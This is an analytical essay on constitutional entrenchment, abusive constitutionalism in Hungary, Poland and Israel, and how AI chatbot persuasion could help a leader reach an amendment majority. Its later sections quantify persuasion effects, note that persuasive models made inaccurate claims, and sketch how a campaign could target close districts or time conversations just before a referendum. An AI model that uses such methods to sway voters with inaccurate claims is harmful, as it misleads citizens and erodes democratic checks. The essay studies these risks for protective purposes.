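# Unamendable Clauses and Basic-Structure Review as Protection Against Executives Who Use AI

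## What constitutional entrenchment is and how it is meant to protect

A constitution is the law that sets up a state's institutions, divides power among them and guarantees rights to citizens. In most countries it is a single document that ranks above all other law. An amendment is a formal change to that document. Entrenchment makes a constitutional rule harder to change than an ordinary law, or impossible to change lawfully.

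The rules that constitutions entrench include those on the separation of powers. A legislature makes the laws, an executive (a president, or a prime minister with a cabinet) carries them out, and independent courts settle disputes about them, so no single office can write a rule, enforce it and judge the complaints against it. A leader with enough votes can escape this arrangement by amending the constitution, without using the army. ConstitutionNet's *A Year in Constitution-Building*, a review from the intergovernmental body International IDEA, reports that anti-democratic actors drove the overwhelming majority of the constitutional amendments adopted in 2025, and that one of their aims was to concentrate power in the executive.

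Some constitutions forbid the most dangerous amendments, and some courts annul such amendments even where the text does not prohibit them. Lawyers developed both devices with ordinary politicians in mind. A leader who uses AI to gather votes would test them differently, and little research so far connects AI persuasion with unamendable clauses.

### From ordinary law to unamendable clause

Ordinary laws have the least protection against change. A legislature passes them by simple majority, meaning more votes for than against, and the next majority can repeal them in the same way. They are deliberately left open to change, which Hohnerlein (2024), in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, ties to the equality of citizens, because today's minority must have the chance to become tomorrow's majority and change the law.

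In Israel, very little separates a constitutional rule from an ordinary one. The country has no single constitutional document, and its parliament, the Knesset, passes its "Basic Laws" by the same procedure as any statute. A few sections have more protection. Tsebelis (2025), in *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, describes one on Jerusalem that bars the transfer of authority to a foreign body. Changing it takes the votes of 80 of the 120 members, but changing the section that imposes the 80-vote rule takes only 61. A government with 61 votes could therefore repeal the 80-vote rule and then change the section on Jerusalem.

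Most constitutions make amendments harder to pass than ordinary laws. The most common requirement is a supermajority, a share of votes well above one half, such as three-fifths or two-thirds. The Czech constitution requires three-fifths in both chambers of parliament. Tsebelis describes how a proposed right to use firearms against terrorism passed the lower chamber easily but fell seven votes short in the Senate, where the Social Democrats held 25 of the 81 seats. Two Senate elections later they held three, and in 2021 a gun-rights amendment passed under the same three-fifths rule because the opposition had shrunk.

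Other procedures involve more people or take more time. In a referendum, citizens vote on the amendment directly. The United States requires approval by two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then by three-quarters of the states. Belgium requires two parliamentary votes with a general election between them. Constitution-makers can combine these requirements, and some combinations are much harder to meet than others, but enough votes in the right places at the right times will satisfy any of them.

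An unamendable clause, or eternity clause, is the strongest form of entrenchment because the constitution's text exempts it from the amendment procedure. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* notes that even a parliamentary consensus with strong popular support may not be enough to change the protected content. Garoupa and Botelho (2021), in *Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules*, studied 37 European and neighbouring countries and did not find that those with easier amendment procedures compensate with more limits on content. Denmark and Iceland score low on both measures, while Germany and Cyprus score high on both.

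Constitutional entrenchment is about as old as modern written constitutions. Delaware put its declaration of rights beyond amendment in 1776. The best-known early example is Article V of the US Constitution, under which no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. This gives each state a veto rather than banning the change outright. Norway went further in 1814 by barring amendments that contradict the constitution's principles or alter its spirit, and the clause is still in force as Article 121. In 1884, French republicans, who had recently won a long struggle with the monarchists, passed an amendment declaring that the republican form of government could not be revised.

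Legal scholar Yaniv Roznai's *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (2017) provides the best available count of how many constitutions enacted in each of three periods included unamendable provisions.

| Period of enactment | Share with unamendable provisions |
|---|---|
| 1789–1944 | 17% |
| 1945–1988 | 27% |
| 1989–2013 | 53% |

These are shares of the constitutions written in each period, not of those in force today. They count only written provisions, so they leave out limits that judges have inferred, as in India.

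Having an unamendable clause also does not guarantee that it protects the right things. Suteu (2017), in *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making*, lists what drafters in fragile transitions often declare unamendable: the number of presidential terms, human rights and democracy, the republican or monarchical form of the state, its territory, the territorial division of power, and secularism or an official religion. The division of power between president, parliament and courts is not on the list, though some constitutions protect part of it. Romania's 1991 constitution, for instance, makes the independence of the judicial system unamendable.

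### Constituent power and the limited trust

When two legal rules have equal rank, lawyers normally let the later one prevail. A defender of unamendability therefore has to show that one generation's prohibition outranks an amendment that the next generation has passed by the correct procedure.

Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, a political writer of the French Revolution, distinguished in *What Is the Third Estate?* between constituent power, the power to make a constitution, and constituted power, which a constitution creates. Parliaments, presidents and courts hold constituted powers and must stay within them. The nation holds the constituent power, which Sieyès thought no procedure could bind.

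The power to amend fits neither category well. Whoever holds it can rewrite the constitution, but holds it only because the constitution provides for it. The French National Assembly faced this difficulty when it debated the Constitution of 1791. The deputy Barnave argued that a constitution could regulate partial amendment but could neither predict nor control its own total replacement, since that power belonged inherently to the nation. The finished text likewise acknowledged the nation's right to change its constitution, but required amendments to go through three successive legislatures and a special Assembly of Revision, whose members had to swear to keep to the matters before them. French lawyers came to call the power to replace a constitution original constituent power and the power to amend it derived constituent power.

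Scholars disagree about what follows from the distinction. On a formal reading, the only difference is whether the actor follows the constitution's rules, and an amending body that follows them may change anything the text does not expressly protect. On a substantive reading, which Roznai associates above all with the German jurist Carl Schmitt, certain fundamental decisions define a constitution, and no amendment can change them. For example, Schmitt held that an amendment could not turn a president into a monarch.

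Roznai's own theory joins the two readings through the idea of delegation. The people, as makers of the constitution, delegate the power to amend it to an agent, or more exactly a trustee, someone who manages property for another person on fixed terms. A trustee has wide powers over the property but no authority to destroy the trust. Roznai therefore calls the power to make a constitution primary and the power to amend it secondary. A rule made under the primary power outranks one made under the secondary power, even if the second rule is newer, just as a constitution outranks a statute. On this theory, some limits apply even without an unamendable clause. The amending body may not destroy the constitution or its basic principles, and it must act in good faith.

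Most unamendable clauses do not list themselves among the things they protect, so politicians can try to repeal the clause first and then pass the forbidden amendment. Portugal altered its own clause in 1989, dropping the collective ownership of the means of production from the protected list, and nobody asked the court to review the change. To prevent this, Roznai would read such clauses as implicitly protecting themselves. But by the same reasoning, only the primary power can bind the secondary one, so a clause added by amendment, as the French one was in 1884, can also be removed by amendment.

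Critics object that a delegated amendment power is not necessarily limited in content, because a delegate could observe every procedural rule and still replace the constitution. Roznai replies that an agent is never the equal of the principal. That seems right about agents in general, but it does not settle how wide this particular mandate is, since a principal can grant broad authority, as in a general power of attorney. This difficulty remains where judges infer the limits, but it mostly disappears where the founders wrote an express prohibition, because the text states the limits.

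*Assessing Constitutional Amendment* (Pou Giménez, 2025) argues that the old hierarchy of constituent power, amending power and everyday legislation no longer matches how constitutions change. In Mexico and Brazil, amendment has become routine politics. Populist leaders also present themselves as the true voice of the people, in effect claiming constituent power for themselves. *Balancing Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (Çapar, 2024) argues that no unlimited constituent power exists, which would leave these leaders less to claim. It bases the limits on amendment on the idea of constitutionalism and on binding international human rights norms.

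### The protective argument in five premises

As a defence of the separation of powers, the case for unamendability comes down to five premises.

1. A constitutional rule puts the separation of powers out of reach of amendment.
2. A leader who wants to change the constitution must use the procedure that the constitution regulates.
3. An independent court reviews the result and annuls an amendment that breaks the rule.
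4. Officials obey the court.
5. A leader whom the court has blocked does not then succeed by force.

If all five hold, the separation of powers survives the attempt.

Drafters or judges create the rule. Under delegation theory, the leader must keep to the amendment procedure because an amending body has no authority outside the procedure that created it. The court matters because, as Hohnerlein observes, constitutional constraints on law-making work best when an independent institution can check compliance. Some countries have no such check on amendments. Pou Giménez reports that Mexico's Supreme Court does not review them even for procedural mistakes. The doctrine also offers no remedy where an autocrat already controls the judges.

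Hohnerlein argues that political actors normally obey constitutional rules, either from moral duty or because they expect others to obey them too. The second motive is fragile because those expectations can collapse quickly. As for force, Hohnerlein concedes that no norm can exclude a revolution but considers it an extraordinary and risky step that politicians normally avoid. Both claims describe how politicians normally behave, so they may not hold for a leader set on ruling alone.

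The argument is attractive because it does not depend on the size of the leader's majority. A two-thirds rule protects only while more than a third of legislators withhold their votes, and the margins in real attempts can be tiny. Besides the seven missing votes in the Czech Senate, Tsebelis records a 2017 proposal in Benin, covering about a third of the constitution, that failed by three votes, and a US amendment against flag burning that failed in the Senate by one. A leader could close such gaps with a manufactured majority, meaning a majority of seats or votes that overstates lasting public support because of electoral rules or manipulation, and AI persuasion might make one easier to produce. An unamendable clause blocks majorities of any size, including large and considered ones, which is the standard democratic objection to such clauses. Extending the argument to AI is an inference,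 since the legal literature focuses on populists who use conventional means.

The limits on amendment apply in principle whatever the size of a leader's majority, but a large majority can still weaken them in practice. A leader with four-fifths of the seats may find it easier to choose the judges, and officials may hesitate to defy a president whom most of the country supports. Roznai's doctoral thesis, *Unconstitutional constitutional amendments* (2014), and *The Spectrum of Constitutional Amendment Powers* (2015) arrange amending powers along a spectrum and link the limits on them to the procedure used. On that view, courts could review an amendment more gently if it survived a demanding procedure with wide popular participation than if a legislature pushed it through alone. Winning a referendum may therefore also help a leader in court.

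### A test amendment

An imaginary case makes it easier to compare the doctrines. Take a country with an elected president, an elected legislature and independent courts. Two-thirds of the legislature pass the following amendment, and the voters approve it in a referendum:

> The President may make, change and repeal laws by decree. The President shall appoint every judge.

The president can now legislate alone by decree and choose everyone who might rule on whether the decrees are legal. Nobody has broken a procedural rule. Elections continue, the legislature still meets, and the list of rights is unchanged.

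If the constitution is protected only by a supermajority and a referendum, the amendment is valid once it passes both. If there is an unamendable clause, the result depends largely on the wording. A guarantee of equal votes in the Senate would not block the amendment. A French-style republic clause might not cover it either if judges take "republic" to mean only that there is no king, although Schmitt's example of the president who becomes a monarch suggests a wider reading. Norway's ban on altering the constitution's spirit would be a natural ground for annulment, but judges would have to decide what that spirit is. In a country with no unamendable clause, a court that accepted Roznai's theory could still annul the amendment by holding that the separation of powers is a basic principle that no trustee may destroy.

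## Abusive constitutionalism: dismantling checks by lawful amendment

Even without AI, several elected governments have used lawful amendments to weaken courts and tilt elections. In *Abusive Constitutionalism* (2013), David Landau named this practice and defined it as using mechanisms of constitutional change to erode the democratic order. He cited then-recent events in Hungary, Egypt and Venezuela.

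The definition of abusive constitutionalism has three elements. First, the leader formally amends or replaces the constitution. Second, the change makes the state significantly less democratic, typically because those in power become hard to remove and the courts and other watchdogs can no longer check them. Third, the country stops short of full dictatorship because it still holds elections.

### How it differs from a coup, a partisan reform and a statute

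In a coup, soldiers or politicians openly break the constitution. Landau thinks would-be autocrats turned to amendments because coups had fallen out of favour. Dixon and Landau's *Abusive Constitutional Borrowing* (2021), a reply to critics of their book of the same name, adds that open attacks on democracy became riskier once other democracies and regional organisations began to punish them with sanctions. This may overstate the difference between coups and amendments, though. *On Abusive Constitutionalism*, a critical response to Landau, points out that Latin American coups also came with elaborate constitutional arguments, and that in one case the new rulers never formally abrogated the constitution.

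Ordinary partisan reform is harder to distinguish from abusive constitutionalism, since most governments hope to gain from the changes they make. Tushnet (2021), in *Review of Dixon and Landau's Abusive Constitutional Borrowing*, gives the example of Brazil's family payments, the *bolsa família*, which President Lula expanded because doing so was both good policy and good politics. Nobody would call that an attack on democracy. A party with an ambitious programme may also have honest reasons to change the constitution, because it has only a few years before the next election and judges chosen by the parties it defeated may be blocking the laws it promised. Landau's concept depends on whether the party's opponents keep a realistic chance of winning and governing. Dixon and Landau call the institutions and rights that preserve this chance the democratic minimum core.

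Poland after 2015 is a borderline case because the governing Law and Justice party (PiS) used ordinary legislation rather than constitutional amendment. PiS had won about 38% of the vote and 51% of the seats, enough to pass statutes but not to amend the constitution. It first targeted the 15-member Constitutional Tribunal. Shortly before the election, the outgoing government had filled five seats on the Tribunal, including two that would not fall vacant until December, after the new parliament had taken office. The Tribunal held those two appointments invalid, but PiS treated all five as void. PiS then rewrote the Tribunal's procedures by statute, which paralysed it for a time and let new laws escape review. The Tribunal later became an instrument of the government.

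By 2019 PiS had also brought the prosecutors, the civil service and much of the media under political control. Rogers and Bisarya, in *Constitutional Design After Backsliding*, stress that PiS did all this in one term, with a simple majority and without amending the constitution.

Landau's 2013 definition does not cover Poland. In *Healing Liberal Democracies*, Dixon and Landau (2022) widened it to include statutes, court rulings and changes in executive practice, and they expect leaders to choose among these according to their strength in parliament. The wider definition describes the political danger better, but the narrower one shows more clearly what an unamendable clause can do, because a court enforcing a ban on certain amendments has nothing to annul if the government never amends. A court could still strike down a statute that violates the constitution, but the Polish government had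 first disabled the court with that power. The second premise of the protective argument, that change must go through the amendment procedure, therefore fails when a leader needs only statutes.

### The usual order of steps

*Designing Resistance* (Bisarya and Rogers, 2023) catalogues the tactics that elected leaders have used to erode democratic institutions. In a later article, Bisarya and Rogers sort these into twelve groups, from packing courts to prosecuting opponents selectively. Leaders combine the tactics in different ways, but those with the votes to amend the constitution often use them in the following order.

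1. **Win a large majority.** The size of the majority decides whether the leader can amend the constitution alone or has to make do with statutes.
2. **Weaken the court.** Rogers and Bisarya find that leaders consistently go for the judiciary first, which makes sense because a working court could annul everything that follows. The government removes judges or cuts the court's jurisdiction, appoints its own people, and then restores the court's powers once the court is on its side.
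3. **Change the electoral rules.** Governments redraw districts, make it harder for opposition parties to compete, or add and remove groups of voters.
4. **Lengthen tenure.** A president may adopt a new constitution and claim that the count of terms starts again, move to the post of prime minister, or get a friendly court to strike down the term limit. Governments can also give loyal officials unusually long terms.
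5. **Make reversal hard.** Rogers and Bisarya call this "harpooning". The government requires a supermajority to undo its changes, and uses gerrymandered districts to keep the opposition from ever winning one.

In Ecuador, President Rafael Correa removed all presidential term limits by amendment in 2015. His chosen successor, Lenín Moreno, turned against the change and restored a two-term limit by referendum in 2018.

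Speed helps a government at every stage, because if it finishes changing the rules before the next election, it faces voters under those new rules. In the first 100 days after Robert Fico took office as Slovak prime minister in 2023, parliament used fast-track procedures to pass more than 72% of bills, including one that abolished the special prosecutor's office.

### Hungary's two-thirds majority

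Hungary is the standard example of a government that went through the sequence with a majority large enough to amend the constitution. In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally, the small Christian Democratic party KDNP, won 52.7% of the party-list vote. Readers can calculate the alliance's majority from the official results in *Republic of Hungary, Parliamentary Elections, 11 April 2010* (2010), a report by OSCE/ODIHR, Europe's main election-observation body.

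| How the seats were filled | Seats | Won by Fidesz–KDNP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-member districts | 176 | 173 | 98% |
| Regional party lists | 146 | 87 | 60% |
| National compensatory lists | 64 | 3 | 5% |
| Total | 386 | 263 | 68% |

The districts gave the alliance enough seats to amend the constitution. Only one candidate can win a district, so a party that leads almost everywhere takes almost every seat, however many people voted for somebody else. The compensatory lists were supposed to correct this by giving seats to parties whose votes had elected nobody. One interviewee told the observers that the lists were meant to keep the opposition at about a third of parliament. Other parties received 61 of the 64 list seats, but the alliance's opponents still won only 123 seats in all, six short of the 129 they needed to block an amendment.

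A two-thirds majority in Hungary's 386-seat parliament required 258 seats, and Levy (2010) noted in *The FIDESZ wins the 2/3 majority in the Hungarian Parliament* that the alliance had won five more than that. Seats allocated in strict proportion to the list vote would have given it about 203, enough to govern but about 55 short of the number needed to amend the constitution. The two-thirds majority was therefore manufactured by the seat allocation rules, without fraud. The observers found a generally level playing field, and the electoral system dated from 1989, long before Orbán's government could have shaped it.

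The two-thirds rule had worked until then. Officials told the observers that a recent attempt to change the electoral system had failed because it fell short of two-thirds, and they praised the rule for keeping electoral law stable. But it offered no protection once one alliance had that many votes. Kim Lane Scheppele explains in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) that a single two-thirds vote in Hungary's only chamber was enough to amend the constitution. The alliance did not need another party, a referendum or an intervening election.

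Hungary's parliament used this power quickly. *Why Does Backsliding Depth Vary* (Benaidja and Bakchiche, 2026) describes how parliament took budget and tax laws out of the Constitutional Court's jurisdiction and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. In April 2011 parliament replaced the whole constitution with a new Fundamental Law, which Fidesz had drafted inside its own parliamentary group. When the court struck down some of the transitional provisions, parliament wrote them into the Fundamental Law in March 2013. The same amendment cut back the court's power to review amendments, a power that might have stopped later ones.

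Loyalists meanwhile took over the national bank, the judicial administration and other offices for extended terms. *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele 2012) argues that some of these posts came with a veto over what future governments could do. The prime minister's own tenure did not need lengthening, so the long terms went to the officials around him.

The electoral reform of 2011 shrank parliament from 386 seats to 199, ended the second round in the districts and redrew their boundaries. OSCE/ODIHR's *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections, 6 April 2014* records 106 district seats and 93 list seats, so the districts' share of parliament rose from 46% to 53%. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hungary's leader claims mandate, dismissing EU concerns* reports that Fidesz and its ally fell to about 44% of the vote in 2014 but won 133 seats, exactly the number needed for two-thirds.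 The gap between their share of seats and their share of votes had grown from about 15 percentage points to about 22. The new rules cannot explain all of that increase, since winner-take-all districts also reward a party whose opponents are divided, and the observers also criticised biased media coverage. Still, the alliance would have lost its power to amend the constitution alone if it had won one seat fewer, so a small number of votes in one close district could have decided whether it kept that power.

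Benaidja and Bakchiche argue that the depth of the damage to democracy depended on whether a government could amend the constitution or only pass statutes. They use the liberal democracy index of V-Dem, a research project that scores countries from 0 to 1. Hungary fell from 0.76 in 2010 to 0.54 in 2014 and 0.44 in 2022, while Poland fell from 0.82 in 2015 to 0.58 in 2022. PiS lost power at the October 2023 election, whereas Orbán stayed in office until he lost the April 2026 election.

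Two countries are too few to settle the question, and Poland differed in other ways. Its directly elected president could veto laws, and Andrzej Duda, though a PiS candidate, vetoed a Supreme Court bill in 2017 and a media law in 2021. Repealing statutes has also not been enough to repair the damage. Judges appointed under the PiS system kept hearing cases after the government changed, and in 2024 the new majority resorted to refusing to recognise the Constitutional Tribunal. An amending majority probably makes the damage deeper and more durable, but Poland's score on the index fell by 0.24 in seven years without one.

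### The dispute over the word "abusive"

In 2023 Israel's government announced plans to let the Knesset override Supreme Court rulings, to change the court's procedure, and to give the governing majority much more say in choosing judges. In *Judicial Reform or Abusive Constitutionalism in Israel*, Roznai, Dixon and Landau (2023) judged the changes "abusive" or at least "proto-abusive", because they threatened the court's power and independence and could do more harm if combined with later measures.

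A supporter of the Israeli plan could answer that Canada and the United Kingdom also give the legislature the last word over judges, and that scholars have praised them for it. *How to Detect Abusive Constitutional Practices* (Petrov 2024) opens with this comparison. If the same rule is admirable in those countries, critics who call it abusive in Israel may only be expressing dislike of the government that proposed it.

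Tushnet had made the general case for this suspicion two years earlier, when discussing other countries. Almost any constitutional change can strengthen democracy in one place and weaken it in another, so one cannot tell a reform's purpose from its text. Dixon and Landau's book therefore relied mainly on intent, and called a change abusive when would-be authoritarians knowingly targeted the democratic minimum core. Tushnet agrees that intent is the right criterion but doubts that anyone can identify it neutrally. Following the amendment procedure, as Fidesz did, is hardly evidence of bad faith, so observers end up judging intent by whether they find the government's programme acceptable.

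Tushnet also complains that the book relies on opponents of the Hungarian and Polish governments, including Halmai and Scheppele, for its account of those countries' law. In the Polish dispute, for instance, one could argue that the two improper December appointments tainted all five, and Tushnet wants to see the Tribunal's reasoning before calling the PiS position implausible.

This is a serious objection to judging motives. Parliaments have hundreds of members with mixed motives, and few will admit to wanting a less democratic country. But in their reply Dixon and Landau also describe a weaker sense of abuse, which requires only that a change materially harms the democratic minimum core. They deliberately limit that core to regular, free and fair multiparty elections, political rights, and the checks needed to protect both. People who disagree about taxes or immigration can still agree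 on whether an opposition party has a fair chance of winning.

Petrov turns the weaker sense into a test of foreseeable effects, with three steps:

- Would the change substantially impair a particular check on the government, either by leaving it unable to work or by putting it under the government's control?
- How would the change interact with the rest of the constitution and with other reforms, and would enough checks remain?
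- Do any safeguards reduce the harm?

The damage counts as substantial if it lets those in power, acting alone, endanger the work of the bodies meant to hold them to account.

The test explains why the same override can be judged differently in different countries. Israel has a single legislative chamber and easily amended Basic Laws, and its government sought more control over judicial appointments at the same time as the override. In a country with other strong checks, an override would leave more limits on the government in place. People can still disagree about how much harm is "substantial", and Petrov does not promise clear-cut answers. But they would at least be arguing about who appoints the judges and who can block a law, which outsiders can verify. Hungary's seat counts likewise come from official results, so they do not depend on trusting Orbán's critics.

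But Petrov designed the test for scholars. A court faces a harder task because it may have to rule before most of the effects appear. The imaginary amendment that lets a president legislate by decree and appoint every judge would fail it at once. Adding four judges to a court of eleven looks harmless by itself and becomes dangerous only when combined with the cuts to jurisdiction, the loyal appointments and the new electoral law. A court that weighs a government's whole programme can see the danger, but Rogers and Bisarya warn that such rulings risk drawing judges too far into politics. As early as 2013, Landau considered the doctrine of unconstitutional amendments either difficult to use against abusive constitutionalism or easy for would-be autocrats to avoid.

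## What AI could add to a leader's search for votes

Governments have won amendment majorities without AI, as Hungary's did in 2010, so the relevant case is a leader who falls somewhat short of one. AI could help such a leader change voters' minds, which matters most in a referendum. It could also help the leader's party win more seats with the same public support, by drawing a more favorable district map or raising turnout among supporters. If the leader is only a few votes short in parliament, AI could help put pressure on individual legislators.

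The evidence for these routes is very uneven. Researchers have tested voter persuasion on tens of thousands of people. For turnout, they have measured what people say they will do and small political acts such as signing a petition. The experiments did not cover district maps or include legislators, so the discussion of those routes below rests on arithmetic and inference. None of the experiments had a real electorate vote on an amendment like the imaginary one, with its rule by decree and hand-picked judges.

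### Persuading voters in conversation

Most of the experiments follow the same design. Participants rate a candidate or a policy from 0 to 100, chat by text for about ten minutes with a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT), and then give a new rating. Researchers tell the model beforehand which side to argue for. They compare these participants with others who chatted about a neutral topic or heard the opposite case, and report the difference in points on the scale.

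*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on whether conversations with AI could persuade voters before elections in three countries. In the United States, 2,306 people talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and afterwards the two groups were 2.9 points further apart than they would otherwise have been. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice as less than one point.

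The gap was about 10 points in Canada and Poland. These gaps compare people who heard arguments for opposing sides, so a single campaign moves its own audience by less. Among Canadians who talked with the model promoting Mark Carney, for example, the share intending to vote for him rose by 5 points.

The experiment closest to a constitutional referendum involved about 500 people in Massachusetts, where voters were about to decide whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents who heard the case for legalisation from an AI model were 15 points more favourable afterwards than strong opponents in the control group, while strong supporters who heard the case against it were about 6 points less favourable. Among people with less extreme views, those who heard the case for a yes vote were 23 points more favourable than those who heard the case for a no vote. The samples were small. There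 were only 99 strong opponents, and the plausible range for the 15-point effect is 6 to 24 points, but even the low end is well above the American presidential result.

One likely reason is that people had firmer views about Trump than about psychedelics. An amendment on how judges are appointed might be more like the psychedelics question, since few voters have thought much about how judges are chosen. But if voters treat the referendum as a verdict on the leader who proposed it, the candidate experiments are the better guide.

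Vargiu and Nai report that roughly a third of the effect lasted a month. That figure comes from the US candidate experiment, and Lin and colleagues did not follow up the ballot-measure participants in the same way. Their planned analysis started from each person's immediate change and estimated that 34% of it remained more than a month later. The estimate was 25% on the pessimistic assumption that everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their old view. A direct comparison of the two groups gave 26%, but the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

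A much larger British study gives firmer evidence that the effect lasts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), had 76,977 people talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. They also estimated that a campaign using the best combination of model, instructions and extra training could shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had started out opposed.

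Models persuaded people most when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence, and the more checkable claims a model made, the more people's opinions shifted. The claims did not have to be true, and about 30% of them were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions. Extra training also made models much more persuasive. An open-source model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o once the researchers added a second model to pick its most convincing replies.

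Campaigns already employ human persuaders, so AI's value to a leader also depends on how it compares with them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. It also beat professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, by 5.9 points. In a separate test, people could donate to charity from a real £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers increased them by about 7 pence.

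The advantage came from speed and volume. The models wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This suggests that AI would keep its lead in text messages and online chat but might lose some of it in door-to-door canvassing, which the experiments did not test.

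Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Why a real campaign may achieve less

Participants in these studies were paid for their attention. The British 77,000-person study describes getting that attention as a critical bottleneck, because the long, fact-heavy conversations that persuade best are also the ones people are least likely to sit through unpaid. This claim is based on what is known about interest in politics, and the study did not measure it. The debater study notes that the number of people who see a political message usually varies far more than how persuasive the message is. But it also reports that campaigns have begun using AI for two-way text conversations with voters, and that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about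 politics.

Voters may also resent being approached by AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain descriptions of campaign contact, varying whether a human or a chatbot would make it. People judged the chatbot less acceptable and more of a threat to their autonomy, and trusted the organisation behind it less. Such reactions would hurt a party that needs goodwill, though the participants were judging a description and had not talked to the chatbot. The reactions also depend on people knowing that they are dealing with AI, so a leader willing to hide its use could avoid them, at the risk of exposure.

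Warnings also make chatbots less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short notice before the conversation. It explained that people can instruct chatbots to persuade, and that a chatbot may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in attitudes by about half. That is a large reduction from a few sentences, but half the effect remained, and somebody has to put the notice in front of voters. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that a chatbot would also persuade fewer voters if they recognised that it spoke for the government.

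*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive, with a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations. But its search ended in May 2025, and seven of the twelve comparisons involved a single written message, mostly from models of the GPT-3 generation. The later experiments with debaters and canvassers used much stronger models in live conversation, so they are better evidence of what a campaign could do now. Even if AI were only as persuasive as a human canvasser, it would be useful to a leader, because one system can hold thousands of conversations at once.

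The most important limit may be that the opposition can use AI too. If both sides reach the same voters with equally good systems, much of the effect should cancel out. The side that reaches more voters would still have an advantage, and a government often starts with greater reach.

### A referendum in numbers

The effect of an AI campaign on a referendum is roughly the product of three quantities: the share of voters it reaches, the change in opinion among those voters, and the fraction of that change that lasts until they vote. Suppose the campaign reaches 20% of voters, moves them by 10 points, and one third of the change lasts:

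0.20 × 10 × 1/3 ≈ 0.7 points

This assumes that a one-point shift on the opinion scale equals a one-point shift in the Yes vote. In the Canadian experiment, opinions and stated voting intentions did move by similar amounts. The 10-point figure is also an assumption, between the small effects for American presidential candidates and the 16 points for the best-equipped British models.

A shift of 0.7 points changes the result only if the Yes side would otherwise have received between about 49.3% and 50% of the vote. However, the answer is very sensitive to the inputs.

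| Case | Voters reached | Effect in points | Share that lasts | Shift in the Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 10 | one third | 0.7 points |
| Conversations just before the vote | 20% | 10 | all | 2.0 points |
| Conversations five to ten months before | 20% | 10 | 14% | 0.3 points |
| Warnings halve the effect | 20% | 5 | one third | 0.3 points |
| Few voters are willing to talk | 2% | 10 | one third | 0.07 points |
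| Voters use a channel the government controls | 60% | 10 | one third | 2.0 points |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured how many voters a determined government could draw into such conversations. Reach is the larger uncertainty, since it could plausibly vary by a factor of thirty, while the experiments' estimates of the effect differ by a factor of perhaps five. If an opposition with its own AI reaches 15% of voters in the starting case, the government's net gain falls further, to less than 0.2 points.

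Timing is the easiest factor for a leader to control. A government that chooses the date of the referendum can concentrate its campaign in the last few days, so that little of its persuasive effect fades before the vote.

### From votes to seats

Where parliament amends the constitution, the leader needs seats, and electoral rules can turn a small gain in votes into a larger gain in seats. An old rule of thumb for two-party elections in single-member districts, the cube rule, gives a sense of the size. It holds that the ratio of the parties' seats equals the ratio of their votes raised to the third power. If V is a party's share of the vote and S its share of the seats, then:

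S / (1 − S) = (V / (1 − V))³

A party with 52% of the vote receives about 1.08 votes (52/48) for each vote its rival receives. Under the cube rule, the ratio of their seats is the cube of that, 1.27, which gives the party 56% of the seats. With 56% of the vote, the vote ratio is 1.27, its cube is 2.06, and the party gets 67% of the seats. Four more points of the vote bring eleven more points of seats and turn an ordinary governing majority into a two-thirds majority that can amend the constitution. Real elections often depart from the rule. In a proportional system, a point of votes brings only about a point of seats, while Hungary's alliance in 2010 won more seats than the rule predicts.

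Under the cube rule, a party wins two-thirds of the seats with about 55.8% of the vote. A leader on 52% would need nearly four more points, over five times the 0.7 points that AI persuasion adds in the starting case. The same 0.7 points would be enough for a leader already on 55.1%, raising the party's share of seats by almost two percentage points, or about four seats in a chamber of 200. On these figures, AI is more likely to give an amending majority to a leader who is already close to one than to a leader who is far from it.

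A campaign can also win more seats with the same number of conversations by concentrating them in close districts. Suppose a country has 200 districts of 40,000 voters each, and the leader's party narrowly lost ten of them. Reaching 60% of the voters in those ten districts would take conversations with 240,000 people, or 3% of the electorate. If the effect and its persistence are the same as before, the party would gain two points in each district, enough to win any that it lost by less than four points in a two-way race, while the national vote would barely change.

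In drawing district maps, a government probably gains less from AI than from controlling the process. Parties used computers to draw favourable maps long before chatbots existed, and software can help a government only if it has legal authority over the boundaries, as Hungary's parliament did in 2011. AI might improve forecasts of how each neighbourhood will vote, which would let map-makers spread their supporters more thinly across more districts. That would win extra seats if the forecast is right but could lose many if it is wrong.

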